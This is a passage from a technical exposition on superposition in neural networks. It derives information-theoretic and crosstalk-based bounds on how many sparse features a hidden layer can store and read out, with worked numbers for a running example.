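The right-hand side is what the best possible decoder would achieve.

It remains to bound this by a multiple of m. Rotating x preserves the curvature condition, so take h to reveal the first m rotated coordinates, y, and to leave the others, z, hidden. Then

V ≤ E‖y‖² + E‖E[z | y]‖²

The lower limit on curvature keeps the variance of each coordinate below K, so the y term is at most Km. The z term is there because y may be correlated with z. Under the curvature condition, E[z | y] changes at most K times as fast as y, so its variance is at most K² times that of y, or K³m. Adding the two bounds gives V ≤ (K + K³)m for any n and p.

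The total variance is pnμ₂, where μ₂ is the mean square of an active value. Explaining a fraction 1 − ε of it therefore requires

n ≤ (K + K³) / (μ₂(1 − ε)) · m/p

For independent standard Gaussian values, the z term is zero and the constant becomes 1/(1 − ε). In the example, no decoder can then explain 90% of the variance with a width below 90, or more than half of it with a width of 50.

The argument doesn't depend on the form of the readout, so the same limit applies to a ReLU with a bias and to message passing. The conditions on the data are more restrictive and exclude the standard toy model, because values uniform on [0, 1] are neither symmetric about zero nor strongly log-concave. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner expect the bound to hold more widely, but it cannot extend to binary features, because S fully determines their values.

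Telling the decoder S also removes the need to find it, which is the step that would add a logarithm. This doesn't weaken the bound for unrestricted decoders, because Wu and Verdú's decoder reaches m/p without being told S. For the autoencoder itself, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner expect the O(m) bound to be the loose part of their results. Any sharper bound on continuous features in a noiseless bottleneck would have to use the form of the readout.

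### Binary features without noise

A binary feature takes only two values, so its information dimension is zero. Donoho and colleagues conclude that features with any fixed, finite set of values need only o(n) dimensions. In principle one dimension is enough, since a single real number can store each feature's value as a separate digit.

Such an encoder can be linear, with weight 2^(−i) for feature i, but no physical system could use it. Two inputs that differ only in feature 100,000 produce hidden values 2^(−100,000) apart, so the decoder would need h to 100,000 binary places. A code that uses sparsity could need fewer, but the activity pattern still has an entropy of 1,141 bits, and a standard double-precision number has 64 bits.

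Spreading the features over more dimensions relaxes the demand for precision, and Wu and Verdú's bound shows how quickly. With no continuous part in the distribution, and again with directions of length one, the magnification factor becomes

L = exp(nH(p)/m + 1/2)

The exponent is the entropy each dimension has to carry, plus a half. In the example, L is about 5 at a width of 691, 4,500 at a width of 100, and 2 × 10^17 at a width of 20. Halving the width roughly squares the precision that h needs.

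Donoho and colleagues warn that their theorem for discrete features only describes large n, and they expect the n at which it becomes accurate to grow with the number of possible values. Taken literally, the theorem would imply that o(n) dimensions always suffice on a computer, where any number has finitely many possible values. The decoder also has to exploit the discreteness. When Krzakala and colleagues applied a decoder built for Gaussian values to features equal to ±1, with an unstructured W, it did hardly better than ℓ1 recovery.

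### Noise and finite precision

If each dimension carries at most b bits, the counting bound for independent binary features becomes, up to a vanishing correction,

m·b ≥ n·H(p), with H(p) in bits

The right-hand side is the entropy of the activity pattern. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a different entropy, computed from each feature's share of total activation. That entropy equals log n whenever all shares are equal, no matter how rare the features are.

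For Gaussian noise, Shannon's channel capacity gives b. Suppose the hidden vector is h = Wx + noise, and let s be the signal-to-noise ratio, the average squared signal in a coordinate divided by the noise variance. Each dimension then carries at most C = ½ log(1 + s) nats. Carrying the example's 791 nats requires a width of about 2,280 at s = 1, 660 at s = 10 and 343 at s = 100. The capacity formula's constant of 1 corresponds to s of about 6, and a higher s would allow more features.

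If some error is acceptable, the entropy gives way to the rate-distortion function R_X(D), the least information per feature that allows a mean squared error of D. Wu and Verdú quote Shannon's result that the best possible encoder and decoder together achieve

m/n = R_X(D) / C

If active values are uniform on [0, 1] and R² must be at least 0.9, one scheme is to ignore every active value below 0.42, which uses about three quarters of the permitted error. Identifying the remaining active features takes about 490 nats, and storing their values coarsely takes another 18. The total, about 510 nats, is less than two-thirds of what identifying every active feature would take. At s = 10, this reduces the required width from 660 to about 425. A linear encoder cannot selectively drop small values, so it may need a width of more than 425.

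For higher accuracy, the values become the main expense. Suppose the model stores each active value to C nats, the same precision that a hidden dimension has. The hidden vector must then carry nH(p) nats for the pattern and kC for the values, so

m ≥ k + nH(p)/C

The k term is the information-dimension limit, and the other term contains the logarithm, since nH(p) ≈ k(log(1/p) + 1). At C = 1.2 nats per dimension (s = 10), the width is 760, most of which is needed to encode the pattern of active features. The width falls to 215 at 10 bits per dimension and 129 at 40 bits. The two terms are equal when C = log(1/p) + 1, which is 7.9 nats or 11.4 bits at p = 0.001.

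Therefore, no decoder can avoid the logarithm when the hidden vector carries much less than log(1/p) nats per dimension. Above that threshold, an ideal decoder could avoid most of it. The threshold rises slowly as features become rarer, reaching about 15 bits per dimension at p = 0.0001.

### Sparse superposition codes

Shannon's limit allows any encoder, whereas the toy model's encoder only adds up feature directions. For binary features, this restriction leaves capacity unchanged to leading order. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (Barron and Joseph, 2010) describes a code for noisy channels that has the same form as the toy model's encoder. The sender and receiver share n random vectors of length m. The sender transmits the sum of k of these vectors, and the choice of vectors encodes the message.

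In the simplest version the n vectors form k blocks and the sender picks one from each. With 100 blocks of 1,000 vectors this conveys 997 bits, compared with 1,136 for an unrestricted choice of 100. The receiver looks for the allowed sum that lies closest to the received vector. Barron and Joseph prove that at any rate below C the receiver identifies all but a negligible fraction of the chosen vectors, and the probability of doing worse falls exponentially in m. A width of

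m = k log(n/k) / C

plus any fixed percentage is therefore enough.

The proof requires blocks of size at least k^a, where a is about 2.6 at s = 20 and 1.6 at s = 100. The running example has blocks of size 1,000 = 100^1.5, so it falls just short even at s = 100. If p is fixed, the block size stays at 1/p while k grows with n, so the theorem eventually stops applying.

For unrestricted subsets and a random W, Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, prove that the threshold has the same form,

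m* = 2k log(n/k) / log(1 + s)

and that it is abrupt. If m exceeds m* by a fixed percentage, the most likely pattern given h is almost entirely correct. If m falls short by a fixed percentage, no method can identify even a small fixed fraction of the active features. The theorem assumes that k/n tends to zero, so a small fixed p is close to its setting without being inside it. A layer with a random W would thus lose all its features at once if it took on slightly too many. A trained layer could avoid this by giving some features no direction, which lowers n and k together for the features it keeps.

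### How the decoder brings the logarithm back

The receiver in Barron and Joseph's proof compares every allowed sum, which is far too slow to use. They also describe a practical alternative. It takes the inner product of the received vector with each of the n vectors, accepts those above a threshold, subtracts them, and repeats with what is left. If all the chosen vectors have equal strength, this decoder is reliable only up to a rate of

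½ · s/(1 + s) nats per dimension

At low signal-to-noise ratios this rate is close to C. As the noise shrinks, C grows without limit, but this rate never exceeds one half. The widths below are for 100 blocks of 1,000 features, with one active feature per block.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Width with the best decoder | Width with the step-by-step decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,993 | 2,763 |
| 10 | 576 | 1,520 |
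| 100 | 299 | 1,395 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,382 |

The last column levels off at 2k log(n/k), which is also the leading form of the ℓ1 threshold. When the hidden vector is this clean, the logarithm comes entirely from the decoder. The limit arises because the vectors all have equal strength, so those still to be found interfere with one another in every round. Barron and Joseph report that the same kind of decoder approaches capacity if the sender makes some vectors stronger than others, so that the receiver can find and remove those first.

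A single-pass readout cannot remove interference between features. Li and colleagues apply a lemma from the theory of these codes with the channel noise set to zero. For a random W and binary features, they find that, given h, the readings of the inactive features are independent Gaussians with variance ‖h‖²/m, which is close to k/m. An active feature reads about 1, so the effective signal-to-noise ratio of a one-step reading is about m/k, and measuring h more precisely does not improve it. In the noiseless toy model with binary features, exact one-step recovery with random directions needs a width of order k log n because each feature is read separately. The hidden vector has room for far more features than this readout can recover.

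## Estimating capacity for a ReLU readout from crosstalk

The ReLU readout reads each feature separately, so contributions from other active features act as noise, even though a better decoder could infer and subtract them. A threshold can remove much of this noise, but it also distorts the readings of features that are present. Comparing the noise with this distortion gives n ~ m/(p log(1/p)).

### The size of the noise

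Suppose the model gives directions to r of the n features and ignores the rest. Let all r directions have the same squared length a, and write every bias as −ac. The output for a represented feature is then

x̂_i = a · ReLU(x_i + η_i − c)

Here η_i is the crosstalk relative to the feature's own signal, c is a threshold that the reading must exceed, and a rescales what passes the threshold.

On an average input pr of the represented features are active, and their mean squared overlap is about 1/m when r is much larger than m, so the variance of the crosstalk is

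σ² = E[v²] · pr/m

The second moment E[v²] is 1 for binary features and 1/3 for values uniform on [0, 1].

A model with separate matrices for encoding and reading might seem to have more room to reduce the crosstalk. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, show that it does not. They scale the product of the two matrices so that each feature reads itself with weight 1, and they prove that the average crosstalk variance is then at least

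(4p − 3p²)/12 · (n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature, about p/3 when p is small. The proof resembles that of the Welch bound. Equality requires a symmetric product with equal nonzero eigenvalues, which a good tied model already has. Cowsik and colleagues also build such a matrix by hand from orthogonal rows of plus and minus ones, and they named the paper after its woven pattern.

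### The bias that silences absent features

An absent feature should output zero, but it outputs something whenever η exceeds c. Let β = c/σ be the threshold in standard deviations. For Gaussian crosstalk and large β, the mean squared leak is about

E[ReLU(η − c)²] ≈ σ² · √(2/π) · e^(−β²/2) / β³

There are about 1/p absent features for every active one, so the leak per active feature is 1/p times as large. It becomes small compared with the signal once e^(−β²/2) has fallen to about p, which gives

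c² ≈ 2 log(1/p) · σ²

The logarithm comes from the threshold factor, √(2 log(1/p)). The same factor appears in work on memory networks with few active neurons. *Mutual Information of Three-State Low Activity Diluted Neural Networks with Self-Control*, for example, derives it by requiring that the share of neurons wrongly switched on vanish faster than the share that should be on.

In the running example, the threshold is 3.7 standard deviations. About one absent feature in 10,000 still exceeds it, so a typical input has ten small false readings alongside its 100 active features. These add little to the squared error, but they prevent exact support recovery. Silencing every absent feature would require a threshold that grows with log n. When k is tiny compared with n, Li and colleagues calculate that exact recovery with random directions takes a width of about 2k log n, which has the same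 factor of 2.

The value 3.7 comes from the limit of very small p. Guo and colleagues derive a condition for the β that minimises the loss when crosstalk is weak, and solving it at p = 0.001 for uniform values gives about 2.8. This is lower because the β³ in the leak formula makes the leak smaller than the exponential alone would.

### What the bias costs the active features

Suppose σ is small compared with c, as it is when p is very small. An active feature with value v then outputs a(v − c) if v exceeds c and zero otherwise. For values uniform on [0, 1], leaving a at 1 would lose a share 3c² − 2c³ of the feature's second moment. Choosing the best a reduces the share lost to

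(3c² + c³)/4

At small c, longer direction vectors therefore recover about three quarters of the damage.

The c² term is the loss that Guo and colleagues derive in their appendix. They assume crosstalk so weak that the ReLU leaves active features alone, and the bias then only shifts their values. For a general distribution of values, the remaining error on an active feature is c² · Var(v)/E[v²]. Substituting the threshold gives, per represented feature,

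loss ≈ 2 Var(v) · (p² r/m) · log(1/p)

For binary features Var(v) is zero and so is this loss, because every active feature loses the same amount and rescaling restores it.

Cowsik and colleagues reach the same scaling for uniform values by bounding the loss. When m/n is close to zero, crosstalk swamps everything, and the loss is about p/3 per feature, the same as always answering zero. When m/n is well above p but still well below 1, the loss is at most of order

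(p² n/m) · log(1/p)

The derivation uses an output scale of 1 and a bias of size c, proportional to σ√log(1/p). The error from absent features is of order pσ². For an active feature, the error is of order σ² from noise, c² from the shift caused by the bias, and c³ from values too small to clear the threshold. The shift term is the largest, and it is proportional to σ² log(1/p). As p falls, the loss leaves its plateau at smaller values of m/n.

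In the running example, the plateau is 0.00033 per feature. At a width of 5,000, the formula of Guo and colleagues gives 0.000023, or 7% of the plateau. A linear readout of that width would leave 95% of the variance unexplained, because 5,000 is a twentieth of the 100,000 features.

### Replacing the ReLU by another function

Cowsik and colleagues also give a lower bound on the loss of any other elementwise readout, meaning any function applied to each reading separately. The bound also covers functions that filter features, such as one that keeps only the largest readings. They assume the decoder already knows which features are active, but it must still estimate v from the reading v + η. If η is Gaussian and the reading lies between σ and 1 − σ, the variance of v given the reading is at least a constant times σ². The loss per feature is therefore at least of order pσ², or p²n/m.

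The bounds differ by a factor of log(1/p), which measures how much a better function could reduce the loss in the limit by avoiding the shift. A function that zeroes every reading below c and passes the others unchanged has no shift. Its loss includes σ² from noise and c³/3 from the small values it drops. But the advantage is slight at realistic sizes. At a width of 5,000 in the example, such a function needs a higher threshold than the ReLU because each false reading passes at full size, and its loss is only about a tenth lower.

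Cowsik and colleagues conclude that the main source of error is estimating the values of features rather than detecting which ones are present. This holds at widths where the loss is far below the plateau. Near the critical width, a threshold high enough to zero out the absent features also zeroes out many present ones, so detection becomes the main difficulty.

### Representing a feature or discarding it

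To find capacity, Guo and colleagues let the model choose how many features to represent. Each of the n − r discarded features costs about p·E[v²]. Each represented feature costs the loss above, which grows in proportion to r because every added feature adds crosstalk to all the others. The total loss, averaged over all n features, is

(r/n) · 2 Var(v) (p² r/m) log(1/p) + (1 − r/n) · p E[v²]

This is a quadratic in r with its minimum at

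r = E[v²]/(4 Var(v)) · m/(p log(1/p))

The critical width is where this r reaches n:

m* = 4 Var(v)/E[v²] · pn log(1/p)

For values uniform on [0, 1], Var(v) is 1/12 and E[v²] is 1/3, so the prefactor is exactly 1 and the example needs a width of 691. Guo and colleagues use values uniform on [0, 2], which give the same prefactor because it depends only on the ratio of Var(v) to E[v²].

Half this width, 345, would be enough if representing a feature only had to lower that feature's own loss. The width has to be twice that because each new feature also adds crosstalk to the others. At a width of 345, the last feature's own loss is p/3 whether the model represents it or discards it, so representing it doesn't reduce that loss and adds p/3 to the loss on the other features through crosstalk.

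The model always represents more than m features when features are rare and independent. Guo and colleagues show this by starting with m features at right angles to each other and adding another that points in the opposite direction to one of them.

The weak-crosstalk loss is not valid at the width this calculation gives. With m = pn log(1/p), the crosstalk variance is 1/(3 log(1/p)) and the threshold is c = √(2/3) = 0.82. This threshold erases 82% of the values an active feature can take, whereas the formula assumes that it erases none. Including the c³ term, which the formula omits, raises the unexplained share from 50% to 64%. For binary features the formula fails completely, because it predicts a critical width of zero. Guo and colleagues point out that the critical width in their trained models falls as Var(v) increases, whereas their asymptotic expression predicts that it rises. Their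 full numerical approximation gets the direction right.

The scaling survives, because it does not depend on the exact form of the loss. In the limit of small p, the share of a feature that the readout explains depends only on c, and

c² = 2 E[v²] · (pr/m) · log(1/p)

The best r occurs at a fixed value of c, whatever function of c describes the explained share, so it equals a constant times m/(p log(1/p)). The constant depends on how the active values are distributed.

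### The constants

No published source gives these constants for the ReLU readout with clipping included, so the values below come from an original calculation. It uses the same setup as the appendix of Guo and colleagues and agrees with their result at order c². For each r, the calculation sets the bias by the rule above, fits the output scale a, and sums the second moment explained over all represented features. It then picks the r with the largest total.

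Binary features are the simpler case. All active features have the value 1, so as long as c is below 1 they all clear the threshold, and rescaling restores them. Once c passes 1 they all vanish. The total therefore grows with r until c = 1, which gives

r = m/(2p log(1/p))

The example needs a width of 2 × 691, or about 1,380.

For uniform values, the explained share is 1 − (3c² + c³)/4, which factors into (1 − c)(2 + c)²/4. Since r is proportional to c², the total is proportional to

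c²(1 − c)(2 + c)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5c² + 2c − 4 = 0, so c = 0.717. From c² = (2/3)(pr/m) log(1/p) it follows that

r ≈ 0.77 m/(p log(1/p))

The example needs a width of about 900, or 111 features per dimension. At this width, the model explains only 52% of each represented feature's second moment. It outputs zero for every active value below 0.72 and stretches the remaining range back out.

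These are limits for very small p, and some of them are poor approximations at p = 0.001. In the binary case at a width of 1,380, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.27. A threshold of 3.7 standard deviations then equals 1, the value of an active feature, so noise would push half the active features below it. The standard deviation at the limiting capacity is 1/√(2 log(1/p)), which shrinks so slowly that it is still 0.16 at p = 10⁻⁹.

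A better estimate keeps the Gaussian integrals exact and searches over c, a and r numerically. The table compares the results for n = 100,000 and p = 0.001. Its third column is the critical width divided by pn log(1/p).

| Active values | Calculation | Prefactor | Threshold c | Second moment explained | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Limit of small p | 2 | 1 | 100% | 1,380 |
| 0 or 1 | Numerical, p = 0.001 | 2.4 | 0.69 | 57% | 1,640 |
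| Uniform on [0, 1] | Weak-crosstalk formula of Guo and colleagues | 1 | 0.82 | 50% (36% with clipping) | 691 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Limit of small p, with clipping | 1.30 | 0.72 | 52% | 900 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Numerical, p = 0.001 | 1.34 | 0.58 | 49% | 930 |

The constants for binary and uniform values change with Var(v) in the right direction, since binary features have zero variance and need a larger width than uniform ones. The uniform prediction also looks plausible against a trained model. For n = 10,000 and k = 50, the limiting formula gives a width of 344, and Guo and colleagues report full representation from a width of 350.

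The optimum is shallow. In the binary case, representing 7% more or fewer features than the best number lowers the total explained by less than half a percent. A real training run could easily end up with an r somewhat different from the calculated one, so the second digit of these widths means little.

The widths also depend on the criterion. They mark the point where discarding features no longer helps, and at that point the readout recovers about half of the input. For the readout to explain 90% of every uniform feature, the threshold must be about 0.35 or less and the width roughly 3,700, which lowers capacity from 111 features per dimension to 27. By comparison, ℓ1 recovery needs a width of about 935 to return every value exactly on a typical input, which is almost the same width the ReLU readout needs to recover half.

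Replacing the ReLU with another elementwise function would change the estimate only a little. With Gaussian crosstalk and very small p, the best function passes readings above c and zeroes the rest, because a reading below c almost certainly comes from an absent feature. For uniform values it explains a share 1 − c³. Maximising c²(1 − c³) gives r ≈ 0.81 m/(p log(1/p)), with 60% explained, so the gain over the ReLU is about 6%. The logarithm in the capacity therefore comes from reading features one at a time, and no choice of elementwise function removes it.

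### Half a nat per dimension

A short signal-to-noise argument gives the factor of 2 for binary features. Each active feature is a signal with total energy 1 spread over m dimensions, and the other active features are noise with total energy of about k, so the signal-to-noise ratio in each dimension is about 1/k. By Shannon's formula, each dimension carries ½ log(1 + 1/k) ≈ 1/(2k) nats about that feature, so all m dimensions carry about m/(2k). Identifying an active feature takes about log(1/p) nats, because there are 1/p candidates for each active one. Setting these two amounts equal gives m = 2k log(1/p).

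The hidden vector provides a total of m/2 nats across the k active features, or half a nat (0.72 bits) per dimension. Barron and Joseph's step-by-step decoder has the same limit when its vectors have equal strength. At p = 0.001, the entropy of the activity pattern is 791 nats, compared with 691 from the leading term alone, so a width of 1,380 would correspond to 0.57 nats per dimension, and the numerical width of 1,640 corresponds to 0.48.

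Physicists found this limit decades earlier in models of memory. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, review the standard model and extend it. A network of N neurons stores patterns of activity, each with a fraction f of the neurons active, and each neuron compares its total input with a threshold. The other stored patterns add noise to that input. In units of the signal, the variance of the noise is f times the number of patterns per neuron. Patterns per neuron thus take the place of features per dimension, and f takes the place of p. The largest number of patterns per neuron for small f is

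1/(2f log(1/f))

which matches the binary result above. No other choice of continuous connection strengths does better in this limit. The information stored per connection tends to half a nat.

Feng and Brunel also study networks that keep only the sign of each connection. Discarding the size of the connections multiplies the noise variance by π/2, and the capacity falls by the same factor, to 1/(πf log(1/f)). A crosstalk argument predicts this, since capacity is inversely proportional to the noise variance that each stored item adds.

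They also found that at f = 0.01 the networks store only about a third as many patterns as the upper bound allows, and that the gap closes extremely slowly as f falls. The gap exists because the threshold has to stay well below the signal so that active neurons with unlucky noise still fire. At f = 0.001, their correction gives a threshold of 0.65 of the signal and a capacity of about 42% of its limit. The toy model reaches 84% by the calculation above, probably because squared error tolerates losing some of the active features, whereas a memory network has to keep most of the right neurons on to sustain the pattern.

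### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

Everything above depends on how often the crosstalk exceeds about three standard deviations, and two distributions with the same variance can differ greatly in how often that happens.

The accuracy of the estimate depends most on the number of active features. In Li and colleagues' result for binary features, an absent feature's reading is Gaussian, with a variance that depends on the length of the hidden vector. That length varies from input to input, so the overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. With 100 active features and uniform values, the variance fluctuates by about 14%, and the chance of exceeding three standard deviations is about 13% higher than for a single Gaussian. With ten active features, the variance fluctuates by more than 40%, and the chance is roughly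 double. The estimate stops making sense when the expected number of active features drops below one. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.0001, for example, the formula gives 0.9 dimensions.

Cowsik and colleagues check for Gaussian crosstalk with a statistic that compares the cubes of the off-diagonal weights in a row with their squares. It tends to zero when no small group of weights dominates, and it falls as n grows in their trained models. Because the statistic does not account for most inputs being zero, the corresponding quantity for the crosstalk itself is larger by a factor of about 1.3/√p, or 41 at p = 0.001. With evenly spread weights, that quantity is about 2/√k, so the crosstalk approaches a Gaussian as the active count k grows, and a large number of features alone is not enough.

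Training has the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues trained models with vectors forced to equal length and found that the variance of the overlaps was at the Welch bound. Training could lower the loss further only by changing the shape of the distribution, and it gave the crosstalk a thinner positive tail than a Gaussian has. The calculated loss is therefore slightly too high. This asymmetry depends mainly on m/n and disappears as m/n goes to zero, so it should be slight in the running example, where m/n is about 0.01.

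The estimate is less accurate at moderate p because log(1/p) is not large. At p = 0.1 the threshold rule gives only 2.1 standard deviations, and the large-β formula overestimates the leak by a factor of more than two. Approximating the mean squared overlap by 1/m also becomes inaccurate. The full Welch expression replaces r/m with r/m − 1 in the crosstalk variance, which raises the predicted capacity by roughly one feature per dimension. That is negligible compared with 111 features per dimension, but not compared with the three or four that the capacity formula gives at p = 0.1.

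The derivation also assumes that one p describes every feature and that features fire independently. Guo and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. If features fire together more than chance would allow, but no particular pair is special, only the spread of the active count changes. A wider spread raises the loss and the critical width, because inputs with many active features are disproportionately noisy. (In the extreme case where all features fire together, a single dimension can record whether they are on, so the trend must eventually reverse.)

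When activation probabilities differ, Guo and colleagues assign each feature a share of the m dimensions, and the crosstalk variance on a feature is inversely proportional to its share. Expanding around the uniform case, they find that more frequent features take larger shares and need weaker biases. This lowers the total loss by an amount that grows with the variance of the probabilities. The critical width still rises because the rarest features are the last to get directions, so a single average p underestimates the width needed to represent every feature.

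## Theorems for one-step readouts

Several papers prove results about the one-step readout without treating interference as Gaussian noise, as the crosstalk estimates do. In the running example, their guarantees need widths from about 13,000 to more than 100,000, compared with 691 for the capacity formula. Most of the difference arises because they guarantee a correct answer for every feature, and sometimes for every sparse input. All of these results concern storing features, not computing with superposed features.

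### The whole pattern on typical inputs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues take binary features that are active independently with probability p. For directions of length one, they set the bias to

b_i = −½ − p Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)

The ½ puts the threshold halfway between the ideal readings of an absent feature and a present one, and the other term subtracts the average crosstalk. What enters the ReLU is then

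(x_i − ½) + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)(x_j − p)

The readout is positive for exactly the active features if the sum stays below ½ in size for every i.

Each sum has n − 1 independent terms with mean zero. Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that such a sum is large, given its variance and its largest possible term. The variance is at most p‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector, and no term exceeds the largest overlap μ, which frame theorists call the coherence. Adding up the failure probabilities of all n features shows that the readout finds the right pattern with probability at least 1 − δ if

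p ≤ (1/‖W‖²) · (1/(8 log(2n/δ)) − μ/6)

‖W‖² is at least n/m, and it equals n/m when the directions form a tight frame, meaning they cover the m dimensions evenly. If μ is also well below 1/log n, the condition reduces to k of order m/log n.

In the running example, with a failure probability of 1%, the theorem requires a width of about 13,400 even if the μ term is ignored, and about 16,000 with the smallest coherence that the Welch bound permits. Independent random directions satisfy the condition only at a width of nearly 100,000, because they are not quite tight and the largest of their five billion overlaps is about 6.4/√m. Much of the extra width comes from the proof, since the actual crosstalk variance for random directions is close to k/m.

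The same theorem covers the values as well as the pattern. To guarantee that every output is within τ of its true value, the width has to grow by a factor of 1/τ². At τ = 0.1, the guarantee requires over a million dimensions for 100,000 features. At widths below n, the smallest τ the theorem can guarantee in the example is about 0.37.

### The price of getting every feature right

A Gaussian calculation shows how much of the 13,400 is necessary. It is a heuristic, not a theorem. For binary features and random directions, the crosstalk has standard deviation σ = √(k/m). The largest of n absent readings is about σ√(2 log n), and the threshold c has to exceed it. The lowest of the k active readings is about 1 − σ√(2 log k), and c has to stay below that. Both conditions can hold only if

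m > 2k(√(log n) + √(log k))²

This gives about 6,100 in the example, with the threshold at 0.61. If p is fixed and n grows, log k approaches log n, and the expression approaches 8k log n, the leading term of the theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues. In that limit, their halfway threshold is the right choice and their constant of 8 is no larger than necessary.

Allowing a small fraction of errors removes the dependence on n. The threshold can then drop to σ√(2 log(n/k)). This gives the same bound as the crosstalk estimate for binary features, m > 2k log(1/p), or about 1,380.

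*Variable selection with Hamming loss* (2015) proves a version of this contrast in a simpler setting, where each of d coordinates has independent Gaussian noise and s of them carry a signal. A threshold of σ√(2 log d) is enough for exact recovery, while a threshold barely above σ√(2 log(d/s)) is enough for what the paper calls almost full recovery. A layer's readings are not independent, so this result supports the calculation but doesn't prove it.

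At realistic sizes, "a small share" has to be interpreted carefully. The table uses the same Gaussian approximation, with 100 of 100,000 features active and the threshold that minimises the number of errors.

| Width | Active features missed | Absent features reported as active |
|---|---|---|
| 1,380 | 50 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 7 | 3 |
| 6,100 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 8,500 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

At a width of 1,380, recovery is only starting to work. A 10% error rate takes a width of about 3,000. At 6,100, roughly one input in five still contains a mistake, and reducing that to one in a hundred takes about 8,500. Going from ten errors per input to almost none therefore takes less than a threefold increase in width. The theorem gives 13,400 for the same 1% failure rate, about 1.6 times the width needed, which is fairly tight for a result of this kind.

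### Every sparse input

Guaranteeing success on every input with at most k active features requires much more width. At a width of 10,000, well-spread directions have overlaps of about 0.01 in size. If feature i is absent and 100 randomly selected features are active, about half of their overlaps with feature i are positive and half negative, and the total is typically around 0.1 in size. But about 50,000 features overlap positively with feature i. If all 100 active features come from that group, their contributions add up to about 1, which is the readout feature i would have if it were present. A random selection produces such an input with probability of only about 2^-100, but a guarantee for every input has to cover it, so the worst-case width grows like k² instead of k.

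A bias can move the threshold up to avoid this error, but then an active feature whose neighbours all overlap negatively with it falls below the threshold. Ivanitskiy and colleagues turn this into an exact test. Some bias works for every input with at most k active features if and only if, for each feature i,

(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in size) < ‖w_i‖²

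The proof compares the highest possible reading of feature i when it is absent with the lowest possible reading when it is present, because the threshold must lie between them. This condition is easy to check for a given W, unlike the corresponding condition for ℓ1 decoding.

The best-spread directions form an equiangular tight frame, in which all overlaps have the same size and that size meets the Welch bound. There the test becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1, provided that some feature has enough overlaps of each sign. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this is the case whenever n > m + 1, by using a known link between such frames and highly symmetric graphs to show that at most one direction can have overlaps mostly of one sign. The largest number of active features that the readout can always handle is then

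half of √(m(n − 1)/(n − m)), after rounding the root up and the half down

which is about √m/2 when n is much larger than m. For 100,000 features and k = 100, the formula gives a width of about 28,400. (Equiangular tight frames exist only for special pairs of m and n, so this is a guide to what such directions could do.)

A one-step readout can sometimes recover an input with more active features than the guarantee covers. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 in size and the guarantee covers three active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with six active features, and the readout recovers all of them at a threshold of 6/7. An absent feature can never pass that threshold, but an active one passes only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive, so it is missed about half the time.

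Random Gaussian directions do worse. With probability at least 90%, the limit on k lies between orders √(m/log n) and √m. The lower bound comes from treating every overlap as if it were as large as the largest. This is nearly accurate when n is much larger than k, because the bad input can use the k largest of n overlaps, which exceed a typical overlap by a factor of about √(2 log(n/k)). In the example, the 100 largest overlaps average about 3.4/√m, so the test would need a width of about 450,000. This is more than n, so random directions cannot give the guarantee there at any width below n.

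Reading each feature along a direction other than its own did not give faster than square-root growth in the tests by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026). In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, they compute the exact limit on the number of active features for any linear rule with a threshold. For each feature, they solve a linear program that finds the smallest number of active features at which a mixture of inputs with the feature and a mixture without it produce the same hidden vector. At widths up to 400, the limit for untrained directions grew as m^0.50. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error had a higher limit, about 10.5 active features at a width of 400, but it grew only as m^0.41. Networks trained on squared error had a limit of one active feature. Borobia and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and do not describe typical use. The squared-error result supports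 this, because the toy model also trains on squared error and represents features by accepting failures on rare inputs.

At fixed p the criteria drift apart as the number of features grows. The table gives features per dimension at p = 0.001.

| Features n | Active count k | Small share of errors | Whole pattern, typical inputs | Whole pattern, every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 72 | 24 | 29 |
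| 100,000 | 100 | 72 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 72 | 12 | 1.25 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 72 | 10 | 1.02 |

The third and fourth columns come from the Gaussian calculations, and the last from the formula for equiangular tight frames. Only the third column matches the claim that capacity is linear in the width. The exact-recovery capacity falls slowly, like 1/log n, while the worst-case capacity falls to almost nothing, because k² grows as the square of n. In the first row the worst case looks cheaper than the typical one. With ten active features the crosstalk cannot exceed ten overlaps, whereas a Gaussian has no upper limit, so the typical-case estimate is too pessimistic there. (The last column also covers only inputs with at most k active features, and a random input often has a few more.)

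### Linear readouts with separate probes

The readouts so far either use one direction per feature for both writing and reading or apply a threshold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study a readout with neither restriction on the directions nor help from a threshold. The hidden vector is h = Ax, a matrix B of probes reads it, and the requirement is

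|(BᵀAx)_i − x_i| < ε for every feature i

for every k-sparse x with values between −1 and 1. They call the use of A linear representation and the use of B linear accessibility, and they point out that researchers often treat the two as the same claim. For representation with an unrestricted decoder, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough, by ℓ1 recovery. For accessibility, they prove that a width of order k² log n suffices and that one of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary.

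The proof of the sufficient width uses random directions with entries ±1/√m and sets B = A. If all overlaps between directions are below ε/k, then k active features contribute at most ε of interference in total. A width of about 4k² log n/ε² makes all the overlaps that small with high probability.

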